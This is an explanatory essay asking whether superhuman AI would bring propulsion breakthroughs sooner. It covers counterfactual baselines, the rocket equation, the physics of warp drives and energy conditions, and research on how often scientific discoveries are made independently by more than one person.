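# Would superhuman AI bring a propulsion breakthrough sooner, or would it come anyway?

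## What it means for AI to speed up a breakthrough

Rockets propel spacecraft by throwing propellant out behind them. A propulsion breakthrough would be any way of moving a spacecraft that removes a limit on present rockets, through either much better engineering or new physics. NASA's Breakthrough Propulsion Physics Project looked only for new physics. Forecasters disagree about how much superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, would speed up the search. Some expect it to produce a breakthrough within a few years. Others think that slow experiments would hold it back, or that human researchers would make the breakthrough anyway.

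Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, takes one of the boldest positions. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology radically faster than people could. She thinks that after a year or two they would likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

Denain and Ho (2026) answered her in July in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They accept half of the argument, that AI could plausibly improve very quickly once it does all of AI research. They question the other half, that enough brilliant workers can build almost anything in a couple of years. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, and a starship is presumably harder than either, but hardly anyone has worked out how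 hard. They outline a procedure for working this out, and could think of only one public attempt at this kind of analysis, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

In early 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a way to compare how much people expect AI to speed up technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in one calendar year. The answer is a speed-up, the factor by which a task or a whole research programme takes less calendar time. On the fastest view, physical technology barely advances while AI is improving itself, and then spacecraft that "would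 have taken centuries at human rates" arrive within months, weeks or even days. On a slower view, AI automates the factories that make its chips as well as the research, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect a speed-up not far above one.

### Sooner, never otherwise, or to AI's credit

"AI will give us near-light-speed spacecraft" can be a timing claim (AI makes the discovery come sooner), a necessity claim (the discovery would never come without AI) or a credit claim (AI deserves the credit for the discovery). People switch between these claims without noticing, although the evidence for each is different.

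Suppose engineers would fly a breakthrough engine in 2045 with superhuman AI, and in 2140 without it. The timing claim is then true, because AI brings the engine 95 years sooner, but the necessity claim is false, because the engine would come anyway. In this example, 2140 is the baseline date and the 95 years are the years saved.

Nobody can know a baseline date to the year, so a forecaster should give it as a probability distribution: perhaps a 20% chance by 2080, 50% by 2140, 75% by 2300, and a 25% chance that the engine never comes. The median number of years saved is a better figure to quote than the average, because any chance of "never" makes the average infinite. In its strict form, the necessity claim is that the chance of "never" is 100%. That requires a reason why human researchers would fail however long they kept trying, and great difficulty is not such a reason. If physics forbids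 the engine, it never comes with AI either, and there are no years to save.

Some of the boldest writing about AI claims that it would bring breakthroughs sooner, while conceding that humans would eventually make them anyway. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that another 500 years of ordinary progress would yield at least molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. It predicts that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up would need about five years. That figure is 500 divided by 100, so it is only as good as those two guesses. The years saved also depend on how long the work would take without AI. A hundredfold speed-up saves 495 years on a 500-year problem but fewer than ten on a ten-year problem.

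Phrases like "centuries at human rates" describe an amount of progress. They translate into a calendar date only if human research keeps up its pace, which it may not. Some of the sceptics whom Cotra describes think that fields would stagnate without AI, so that automation merely keeps progress going at the old rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a race between what AI adds to research and the growing effort needed just to keep a field advancing.

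A steady decline in the pace of research can greatly change the baseline. Suppose an engine lies 300 years of progress away at today's pace. If the pace falls by 0.2% a year, the work takes about 458 years. If it falls by 1% a year, researchers never reach the engine, because all their future progress adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's pace. The necessity claim could therefore turn out true even for a problem well within human ability, because research slowed too much to solve it. Anyone who makes the claim on those grounds has to argue that research will slow this much, which an argument about AI's abilities doesn't establish.

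Credit does not follow from either of the other claims. An AI that beat a human team to an engine by one month would have a fair claim to the discovery, but it would have saved only a month. Asking what would be lost without AI is also not enough to measure its share of the credit. In another Planned Obsolescence essay from 2026, Cotra uses farming to show why. Without people, output would fall by 100% because the machines would sit idle, and without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. Similarly, if an engine in 2045 required both an AI to work out the theory and human technicians to run the test stand, this test would give all the credit to each of them.

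### AGI and superhuman AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Superhuman AI outperforms them. The difference matters for propulsion because a forecast that assumes AI is better than every living physicist may not hold for AI that only matches the best of them.

Other writers set the thresholds differently, sometimes very differently. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Cotra quotes in Planned Obsolescence, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues set AGI lower, at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. People also commonly use the term more loosely. In October 2025, Cotra described a conference panel to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Seven or eight of the ten panellists expected AGI by 2030,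 defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them on the apparent conflict, they fell back on asking what AGI really means. Two people can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive but expect entirely different things of it, including whether it would lead to starships.

For the higher mark, Cotra uses the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Her Planned Obsolescence forecasts for 2026 define it as a system that beats the best human expert in every field at achieving ambitious long-term goals, for about the same time and money. That is close to superhuman AI as defined above. In the interview with Wiblin, she expected it in the early 2030s and described it more narrowly, as better than any expert at tasks a person can do remotely from a computer. A system could meet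 that narrower description without being able to do physical work such as welding a fuel line.

Genewein and colleagues demand much more of artificial superintelligence, or ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010. That date looks arbitrary, but the comparison needs a cutoff because better tools keep raising what people can do. Without one, the experts could even build an ASI and have it solve the problem. An ASI that met this standard still would not be omnipotent. Genewein and colleagues list Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) among the things it might be unable to build.

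### Which AI the baseline leaves out

Comparisons with a world "without AI" have the same problem. The baseline is the course that research would take without the AI in question, so it is undefined until we specify which AI that is. The invented example above left open what tools the researchers of 2140 had. At least three answers are reasonable, and they give very different results when we assign further invented dates to them.

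| Baseline | AI that researchers still have | Baseline date (invented) | Years saved if superhuman AI succeeds in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | None | 2160 | 115 |
| AI frozen at today's level | The systems of December 2026 | 2140 | 95 |
| AI that improves but stays below superhuman | Everything up to and including AGI | 2060 | 15 |

The superhuman AI is the same in every row, so a writer can make it look indispensable by picking the top row or redundant by picking the bottom one.

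Comparing a world with AI to one with no AI at all measures AI's total effect on propulsion. We can draw on history for evidence, since almost all propulsion research so far took place in a world without AI, but the comparison is weaker because that world no longer exists.

Even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would still be able to help a lot with some kinds of research. In November 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 480* that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers and had been open since 2008. The system used a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic and had a complete proof on the third day. A computer checked every step. Genewein and colleagues list other work by current systems, including finding faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and translating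 a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Almost all of this work is in mathematics and software. A propulsion team limited to today's AI would therefore have strong help with its equations, but there is much less evidence that it would have comparable help with its hardware.

A forecaster who uses this baseline should also say whether only AI's ability stays frozen or its price does too. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If ability is frozen but prices keep falling, small laboratories will eventually be able to afford what only the richest companies can now. Freezing prices as well moves the baseline date later.

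The remaining baseline, in which AI improves but stops short of superhuman, is the most demanding test of what superhuman AI itself adds, because it includes AGI that can be copied. Denain and Ho ask readers to imagine a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, they reason, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. But if the first billion only match the experts, they belong to the baseline, and the years they save don't count toward superhuman AI's contribution. AI in general might bring an engine forward by a century, with only a few of those years due to the last step from expert level to superhuman.

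AI probably would not stay below superhuman level for long. Cotra guesses that once AI labour matters more to AI research than human labour does, AI would need perhaps one more year to reach the point where human researchers only slow the work down. If she is roughly right, this baseline describes a brief transition, unless a law or a technical limit keeps AI below superhuman level. It is still the right comparison for a government deciding whether to stop AI progress before AI becomes superhuman, because it shows what the government would give up by stopping. The frozen baseline is better for asking what further AI progress of any kind would do for propulsion.

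### From idea to working engine

A propulsion idea has to pass through several steps before anything flies, and AI may speed up some of them far more than others:

1. Theory: working out whether physics permits the effect, and how strong it could be.
2. Design: turning the effect into a particular engine, with a mass, a power supply and materials that can stand the load.
3. Experiment: testing on the ground whether the effect and the parts behave as the theory predicts.
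4. Construction: building the engine, along with whatever tools, fuel and factories it needs.
5. Flight test: running the engine in space.

The order is looser in practice. A failed experiment sends engineers back to the design, and sometimes to the theory.

The early history of rocketry shows how long the later steps can take. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He derived an equation for a rocket's motion and calculated that liquid propellants such as hydrogen and oxygen would produce fast enough exhaust, while gunpowder would not. This was exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out whether and how a future technology could be built. The first rocket to reach space flew 41 years later. We can't tell from the interval alone how much of the delay came from hard engineering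 and how much from a lack of money or interest, and a cleverer designer could address only some of those causes.

Cotra expects AI to "develop" near-light-speed spacecraft, which could mean finishing a design or flying a craft. A finished design needs only the theory and design steps, perhaps with some experiments to check them, and a population of superhuman thinkers might well produce one quickly. Predicting a flown craft is a much stronger claim because it requires all five steps.

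Estimates differ on how fast AI could get through the physical steps. Cotra told Wiblin that superhuman AI could use human labour to build robots for itself, and that within a year or a couple of years it might control enough of them to run the factories that make its own chips. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagrees with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. He holds that work in the physical world takes much longer than work on software. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable copies.

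## What propulsion physics allows and forbids

AI can't hasten an engine that physics forbids, so a forecaster has to specify which breakthrough they mean before estimating whether AI would bring it sooner. Some proposed engines need only better engineering. Others would work only if a well-tested law turned out to be wrong, or if someone found a kind of matter that nobody has seen in the required form.

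### The limit on rockets

Suppose that a rocket of mass m throws out a small amount of propellant, dm, at exhaust speed v_e. Total momentum stays the same, so the momentum that the rocket gains, m dv, equals the momentum that the exhaust carries away, v_e dm. Each puff therefore adds a speed of dv = v_e dm/m. Adding up the puffs from the full mass m0 down to the empty mass m1 gives Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation:

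Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total change in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. The mass ratio, m0/m1, is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty tanks. It equals e^(Δv/v_e), so it grows exponentially with Δv, and doubling Δv squares the mass ratio.

A tenth of light speed is about 30,000 km/s, and a craft moving that fast would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Hydrogen and oxygen, among the best chemical propellants, leave the engine at about 4.4 km/s. To reach a tenth of light speed with them, a rocket would have to start out about 10^2961 times as heavy as it ended up, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Dropping empty tanks along the way would not make this feasible. If each stage were nine times as heavy as everything above it, the rocket would need 2,961 stages, even with tanks that weighed nothing.

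A better chemical engine would hardly help, because the energy in the propellant limits the exhaust speed. Burning hydrogen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram of exhaust, enough for roughly 5 km/s if all of it goes into motion. Nuclear fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei, releases tens of millions of times as much energy per kilogram. That would allow an exhaust speed of 10,000 km/s, at which a ship would need a mass ratio of only about 20 to reach a tenth of light speed. Braking at the destination would raise the ratio to about 400.

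Speeds close to that of light are much harder to reach. With the rocket equation corrected for relativity, the same fusion exhaust would need a mass ratio above 10^19 to reach 90% of light speed. The best possible exhaust is light, which brings the ratio down to 4.4, but the rocket would have to turn about three-quarters of its starting mass into a beam of light. A fusion rocket is therefore a poor candidate for the near-light-speed spacecraft that Cotra expects.

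### What each candidate lacks

Known physics allows nuclear thermal rockets, fusion rockets and laser-pushed sails, and only the engineering remains to be done. In a nuclear thermal rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen and drives it out at around 9 km/s, twice the speed of a chemical exhaust. For a speed change of 10 km/s, the faster exhaust cuts the mass ratio from about ten to about three. That would be a real gain for travel between planets but would make no useful difference to travel between stars.

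The physics of fusion rockets is known from stars and hydrogen bombs, but nobody has built a reactor that is light enough to fly and can direct its products out of a nozzle. The energy needed is another obstacle. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of light speed has about 4.5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, roughly three-quarters of the energy the world uses in a year.

A sail avoids the rocket equation because its power source stays at home and it carries no propellant. Light has momentum, as Pyotr Lebedev confirmed with measurements he presented in 1900, so a laser beam pushes a mirror that reflects it. The force is twice the beam's power divided by the speed of light, or 6.7 newtons per gigawatt. A 100-gigawatt laser could bring a one-gram craft, like those the Breakthrough Starshot project proposed, to a tenth of light speed in about 45 seconds. The laser would have to stay focused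 on the craft for some 680,000 km, nearly twice the distance to the Moon. Pushing a 1,000-tonne ship at a tenth of Earth's gravity would take about 150 terawatts, roughly eight times humanity's present power use.

No law of physics stops a sail from getting much closer to the speed of light, though the laser's push weakens as the sail speeds up. At least for small probes, Cotra's forecast therefore depends on how quickly AI could design and build enormous lasers and very light, very reflective sails, rather than on new physics.

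Sails and electrodynamic tethers need no propellant because they push on something outside the spacecraft. The tethers are long wires that push against Earth's magnetic field, and they have worked in orbit. A sealed box that sped up with nothing leaving it and nothing to push on would break the conservation of momentum. The EmDrive, a closed metal cavity filled with microwaves, was famously claimed to produce thrust this way, but careful tests found no real thrust.

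Conservation of momentum is hard to give up because it follows from the laws of physics being the same everywhere in space, as the mathematician Emmy Noether proved. A sealed thruster, which expels nothing, would break this law and conservation of energy too. A moving craft gains energy at a rate equal to force times speed, so if the thruster produced one millinewton for every kilowatt of power, above 1,000 km/s the craft would gain energy faster than its power supply delivered it. A lamp shining backwards never has this problem, because it needs 300 megawatts to produce one newton. Physicists could be wrong about momentum, but an AI could not make a sealed thruster work through engineering skill alone. It would have to discover that the law fails, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

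Warp drives are consistent with the conservation laws, but they need a form of matter or energy that we don't know how to produce and may never be able to.

### How a warp drive would work

In relativity, nothing can overtake light locally, but space itself can stretch or shrink at any rate. During inflation, a burst of expansion in the early universe, the distance between two points could grow faster than light could cover it. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, proposed doing something similar around a spaceship, with space contracting ahead of the ship and expanding behind it. The proposal consists of a metric, a formula for the separation in space and time between two nearby events:

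ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

In this formula, v is the speed at which the bubble carries the ship, in units where light has speed 1. The function f equals 1 around the ship, falls across the bubble's wall, and equals 0 outside. Spacetime is almost flat around the ship, strongly curved in the wall, and flat outside the bubble.

The ship is in free fall, so its passengers feel no acceleration, and inside the bubble their clocks keep pace with those at home. If the bubble speeds up for the first half of a journey of length D and slows down for the second half, the trip takes about 2√(D/a), where a is the acceleration that people at home observe. Reaching the nearest star in a year would require an acceleration of about 16 times Earth's gravity and a top speed of more than eight times the speed of light.

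The trouble is what the wall has to consist of. Einstein's equations link the curvature of spacetime to the energy and momentum in it. Physicists often start with some matter and work out the curvature, but Alcubierre chose the curvature and worked out the matter. The energy density came out as

−(1/8π) × (v²ρ²/4r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the centre of the bubble and ρ is the distance from the line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a positive number, so the energy density is never above zero, and in most of the wall it is below zero.

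A warp bubble of this design would need negative energy at any speed, although much less at walking pace. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) lists 37 errors in the field, including the belief that this need comes from travelling faster than light.

Quantum theory allows negative energy in special circumstances, as Alcubierre noted. In the Casimir effect, for example, two metal plates very close together lower the energy of the empty space between them. As dos Santos Pereira recounts in the doctoral thesis *The Warp Drive* (2025), Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford estimated that a warp bubble would need negative energy equivalent to ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. Chris Van Den Broeck later reduced this to a few times the mass of the Sun by changing the bubble's geometry. But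 Ford and Thomas Roman had shown that quantum theory limits both the size and the duration of negative energy. So even with a smaller total, someone would still have to gather the negative energy in one place and keep it there.

### The energy conditions

Physicists use several energy conditions to describe how reasonable matter behaves. For most ordinary matter, they reduce to simple rules about its energy density and its pressure in each of three directions:

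- The null energy condition: energy density plus pressure is never negative in any direction.
- The weak energy condition: the null condition holds, and the energy density itself is never negative. This means that no observer moving slower than light measures a negative energy density.
- The dominant energy condition: the pressure in every direction, positive or negative, is no larger than the energy density.
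- The strong energy condition: the null condition holds, and energy density plus all three pressures is never negative.

Matter that breaks the null condition also breaks the other three. But the conditions are not laws of nature, so something that breaks one is not necessarily impossible. Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021), in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, point out that the universe as a whole seems to break the strong condition. There are signs that quantum effects can break the null and weak conditions on microscopic scales, though matter on everyday scales seems to obey them. A warp drive would have to break them on the scale of a spaceship.

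Santiago and colleagues were responding to three papers that claimed to have avoided or reduced the problem: one by Erik Lentz, one by Shaun Fell and Lavinia Heisenberg, and *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* by Bobrick and Martire (2021). All three checked the energy density only for observers who drift with the flow of space, but the weak condition has to hold for every observer. For example, if an observer at rest measures a positive energy density and a tension (a negative pressure) four times as large, anyone moving past at more than half the speed of light will measure a negative energy density.

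Santiago and colleagues then proved that a very broad class of warp drives breaks the null condition. A small cloud of dust floating in front of the bubble illustrates the proof. Let K be the rate at which the cloud expands. In this class of designs, the null condition implies that K can never increase. Before the bubble arrives, the dust floats in almost flat spacetime and K is close to zero. The wall sweeps over the dust, drags it forward a little and leaves it at rest behind the bubble, where K must again be close to zero. If K changed along the way, it must have increased at some point, so the bubble broke the null condition. Otherwise K stayed at zero throughout, as in a design by José Natário in which the bubble slides through space without stretching it. For that case, Santiago and colleagues calculated the energy density plus the average pressure directly and got a negative result.

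The proof assumes general relativity and applies to localised bubbles where space is flat at each moment and time runs at a standard rate everywhere. Santiago and colleagues say this covers well over 99% of the relevant literature. They list some ways around the proof, including a different theory of gravity, a different definition of a warp drive and large-scale quantum effects, but find none appealing.

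### A slower-than-light shell

In *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024) looked for a design outside this class by letting space curve and clocks run at different rates in different places. They began with a hollow spherical shell of positive-mass matter and added a small shift, the part of Alcubierre's metric that carries the passengers along. They kept the shift small enough that the flow of momentum in the shell never exceeded its energy. On a computer, they checked points throughout the shell for observers moving in 100 directions and at ten speeds, and found that it met all four energy conditions.

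A plain shell with no shift would also meet the conditions, so they simulated light crossing both shells in opposite directions to test whether the warp shell did anything more. The two journeys took the same time in the plain shell but differed by 7.6 billionths of a second in the warp shell, close to the 8.0 billionths they found for Alcubierre's bubble.

The shell has an inner radius of 10 metres, an outer radius of 20 metres and a mass of 4.49 × 10^27 kg, or 2.365 times that of Jupiter. It is more than half a million times as dense as an atomic nucleus. If the same mass were squeezed within a radius of about 6.7 metres, it would be a black hole. The shift reaches only 0.02, or 2% of the speed of light. Fuchs and colleagues think that better designs might cut the mass by orders of magnitude, but even a thousandfold cut would leave a shell of the same size hundreds of times as dense as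 a nucleus. Meeting the energy conditions does not mean that any known material could form such a shell.

The shell also cannot get itself moving. Fuchs and colleagues solved only for a constant speed. They explain that simply accelerating the shell in the equations brings back negative energy, and that propelling it by ejecting matter would require so much matter that the approach quickly becomes unworkable. Bobrick and Martire had already concluded that every warp drive is a coasting shell of material and so needs propulsion. The rocket equation therefore still applies, with the shell as a very heavy payload. Taking a shell of this mass to 2% of light speed with the fusion exhaust described earlier would use nearly two Jupiter masses of propellant, in addition to the shell's own mass.

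Barzegar and colleagues dispute that the shell is a solution. The construction starts from a simple shell with constant density and equal pressure in all directions. They calculate that the pressure at this shell's inner edge would have to be negative, at about −18% of the energy density for the published mass and size. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that clocks inside the hollow run at the same rate as clocks far away, when inside a heavy shell they run slower. Fuchs and colleagues also acknowledged that equal pressures would not work at the inner edge, and recalculated the pressures after smoothing the shell.

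Barzegar and colleagues also ask how a warp drive that always moves at constant speed differs from any other moving object, a complaint that is harder to answer. Fuchs and colleagues concede that passengers who had always been moving with the shell would not need the shift. The shift matters only if the passengers start at rest and the shell then speeds up, and nobody has solved that part.

### Newer attempts

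Papers from 2025 and 2026 have reduced some of the difficulties without removing them. *A Warp Drive with Predominantly Positive Invariant Energy Density* (Rodal, 2025) describes a bubble in which the flow of space has no swirl. Its peak negative energy density is about 38 times smaller than in Alcubierre's design and about 2,600 times smaller than in Natário's. Over the whole bubble, positive and negative energy cancel almost exactly. However, the design still uses flat space and a standard rate of time, so the proof by Santiago and colleagues applies to it, and refinements of this kind could shrink the violation but never eliminate it.

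*Warp Drive in a De Sitter Universe* (Garattini and Zatrimaylov, 2025) describes a warp bubble that needs no negative energy density. Earlier arguments that such energy is required assumed that the flow of space dies away far from the bubble, which it doesn't in an expanding universe. If the bubble moves exactly with the cosmic expansion, its energy density is nowhere negative, and the weak and null energy conditions hold apart from terms that average to zero. But any galaxy in the same place would already be moving that way. The traveller cannot choose a direction, and a journey of any cosmic length would take billions of years. Garattini and Zatrimaylov call the idea impractical and present it as a proof of concept.

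In the boldest recent claim, dos Santos Pereira argues that negative matter density might not be strictly necessary for Alcubierre's geometry. The thesis tries several kinds of fluid as the geometry's source. The simplest, a pressureless dust, led back to empty space, so the claim rests on the more complicated fluids. It is hard to reconcile with the calculation by Santiago and colleagues that observers drifting with the flow never measure a positive energy density in that geometry, whatever the bubble's shape. Another critical paper, *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025), examines Lentz's design.

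A bubble would also have to hold together. Alcubierre specified its shape in advance, so it cannot deform in that model. Buchert and Frackowiak (2026), in *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity*, started with the same bubble, let it evolve under a simple assumption about its motion, and found it unstable. Barzegar and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Katy Clough and others in which the bubble was also unstable, even below the speed of light. They also cite earlier work showing that the crew of a faster-than-light bubble could not create or steer it on demand, and that radiation building up at its edge would probably destroy it.

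None of this proves that every warp drive is impossible. Buchert and Frackowiak still hope that physical warp drives are possible in a more general setting, where the matter moves relative to the flow of space. But nobody yet has a design that accelerates, stays stable and uses matter known to exist.

### The probability that a breakthrough is possible

Much of this research is mathematics and simulation, which superhuman AI could probably do far faster than people. It might find a version of the Fuchs shell that accelerates, or prove that none exists. But any proof would rest on assumptions about physics, and only observation can reveal whether general relativity fails in some extreme setting or nature contains a form of matter that nobody has found. AI could therefore settle fairly quickly what known physics allows, but learning whether undiscovered physics changes that answer might still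 have to wait for experiments.

Any forecast of a breakthrough should include the probability that it is possible at all:

P(breakthrough by a given date) = P(possible) × P(breakthrough by that date, if possible)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a useful warp drive is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that superhuman AI will build one by 2060. The forecast should then be 3%. A more capable AI could raise the 60%, but even a perfect one could not raise the forecast above 5%.

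The first factor varies widely between candidates. It is close to 100% for nuclear thermal rockets, fusion rockets and laser sails, so nearly all the doubt about them is over engineering, money and time. It is close to zero for a sealed thruster. Warp drives are harder to judge, but a high probability would require a reason to expect someone to solve the problems of negative energy, acceleration and stability together. A single probability for "a propulsion breakthrough" hides these differences, because one successful fusion rocket would count as a breakthrough.

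The same distinction applies to the baseline. In the earlier example, human researchers had a 25% chance of never building the engine. Perhaps 10 points of that reflect the chance that physics forbids it. AI can reduce only the other 15, which reflect the chance that people would give up or fail.

A fast search that fails is also informative. Suppose the chance that a workable warp drive is possible is 5%, and that superhuman AI would find a design 80% of the time if one existed. If it searches and finds nothing, the chance drops to about 1%. People might have taken a century to learn as much without it. The AI would not have brought a warp drive any sooner, but engineers could turn to fusion and sails that much earlier.

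## How often discoveries would have been made by someone else

If an engine is physically possible, human researchers might find it without superhuman AI, only later. The best historical evidence on this is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently reach the same result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. In propulsion, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth each derived the rocket equation, and Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each invented a jet engine in the 1930s.

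In 1961, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had collected about 260 cases of discoveries made more than once, concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs a special explanation, and the usual one is that others who were about to make it dropped the problem once someone published. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument by calling single discoveries "forestalled multiples". Merton saw support for it in how much scientists worry about priority, since they would have no reason to hurry without rivals. He also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made again.

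The argument is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any single discovery as a multiple that ended early. Merton himself was more careful two years later, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of scientists working on a problem far enough to avoid duplicated work, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

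Merton also saw a role for genius, mostly in changing when discoveries are made. He thought others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of scientists to do so.

### The discoveries nobody makes

Merton and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled multiple discovery with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a certain discovery within some period. On average, one of them will make it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. More generally, if the average number of independent finds is μ, the chance of exactly k finds is

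P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

and the chance of none is e^(−μ). If every possible discovery has the same μ, that is also the fraction of possible discoveries that everyone misses.

| Average number of finds (μ) | Missed | Found once | Found twice or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

A "missed" discovery is one that nobody makes within the period, though someone may make it later. Even so, the model supports Merton's view less than he wanted. With μ at 2, almost a third of the discoveries that people make have only one finder, and would have been missed without that person. The record leaves out finds that were forestalled while under way, so the true μ is probably higher than an estimate based on the record.

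Estimates of how common multiples are vary widely. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72 (38%), more than one person had succeeded or come close. Under the Poisson model, 38% corresponds to a μ of about 0.9, which means that about 41% of possible inventions are missed.

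Independent discovery appears to be much rarer in ordinary research. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that around 2–3% of scientific papers report something that others also discovered independently. His sources include a 1966 survey of scientists and a study in which 2.9% of protein structures had more than one discoverer. If the share were 2.5%, μ would be only 0.05, and researchers would miss about 95% of what they could have found.

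Differences in importance explain much of the gap. In the protein research, structures that several teams had found drew 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, so they had more rivals.

Clancy also estimates how likely an idea is to go unpublished if its original discoverer drops it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance, it falls to 12%. He concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge don't depend much on their original discoverers, but that more peripheral ones do. The ideas at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Green fluorescent protein, now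 a standard tool for making parts of living cells visible, came from a biologist's curiosity about why a jellyfish glows, which few others were studying. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions of this kind and still has many that were made independently by more than one person, though he calls this weak evidence.

### A count across 40 million papers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched for multiples on a much larger scale, in over 40 million journal articles. They relied on citations, using a measure called the disruption index:

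D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Here N_i is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 10 cite only its references, D is 0.7. A high score means researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. Li and colleagues interpret this as the paper displacing its most-cited reference. When several papers displace the same reference, Li and colleagues count those papers as a multiple.

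Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped them by most-cited reference. The distribution of group sizes had a long tail, with far more large groups than the Poisson model predicts. The same pattern appeared in Merton's 264 cases, in Simonton's 1,434, and in 880 from a database of protein structures. They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right about breakthroughs being inevitable.

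The second half of that conclusion does not follow. A long tail suggests that μ varies between problems, which makes discoveries easier to miss. Suppose μ is 3.9 for half of all possible discoveries and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 2, but researchers now miss 46% of possible discoveries instead of 14%, nearly all of them in the half with the lower μ. Yet 84% of the discoveries they do make are multiples, up from 69%. So most recorded discoveries could be multiples even if researchers missed nearly half of what they could have found. A long tail could also arise because one success draws other researchers to a topic, in which case the later finds aren't independent.

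The grouped papers also may not have made the same discovery. Li and colleagues compared highly disruptive papers with the references they displaced, and found that 62% shared a research field, compared with 1.5% if fields were random. But that is an easy test to pass, because scientists mostly cite work in their own field, and two papers on molecular biology can have very different findings. One of their examples is Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos, which displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection, the circulation of a heated fluid. If another paper displaced Rayleigh's by explaining convection better, the method would group it with Lorenz's, even if it had nothing to do with chaos.

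The cases Li and colleagues examine individually are stronger, though not equally so. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's result is a real multiple, because they separately proved, both building on Kurt Gödel's work, that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in mathematical logic. Li and colleagues also count the double helix, which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953, because Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same mistaken triple-helix model that year. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data, so the two teams' findings were not independent.

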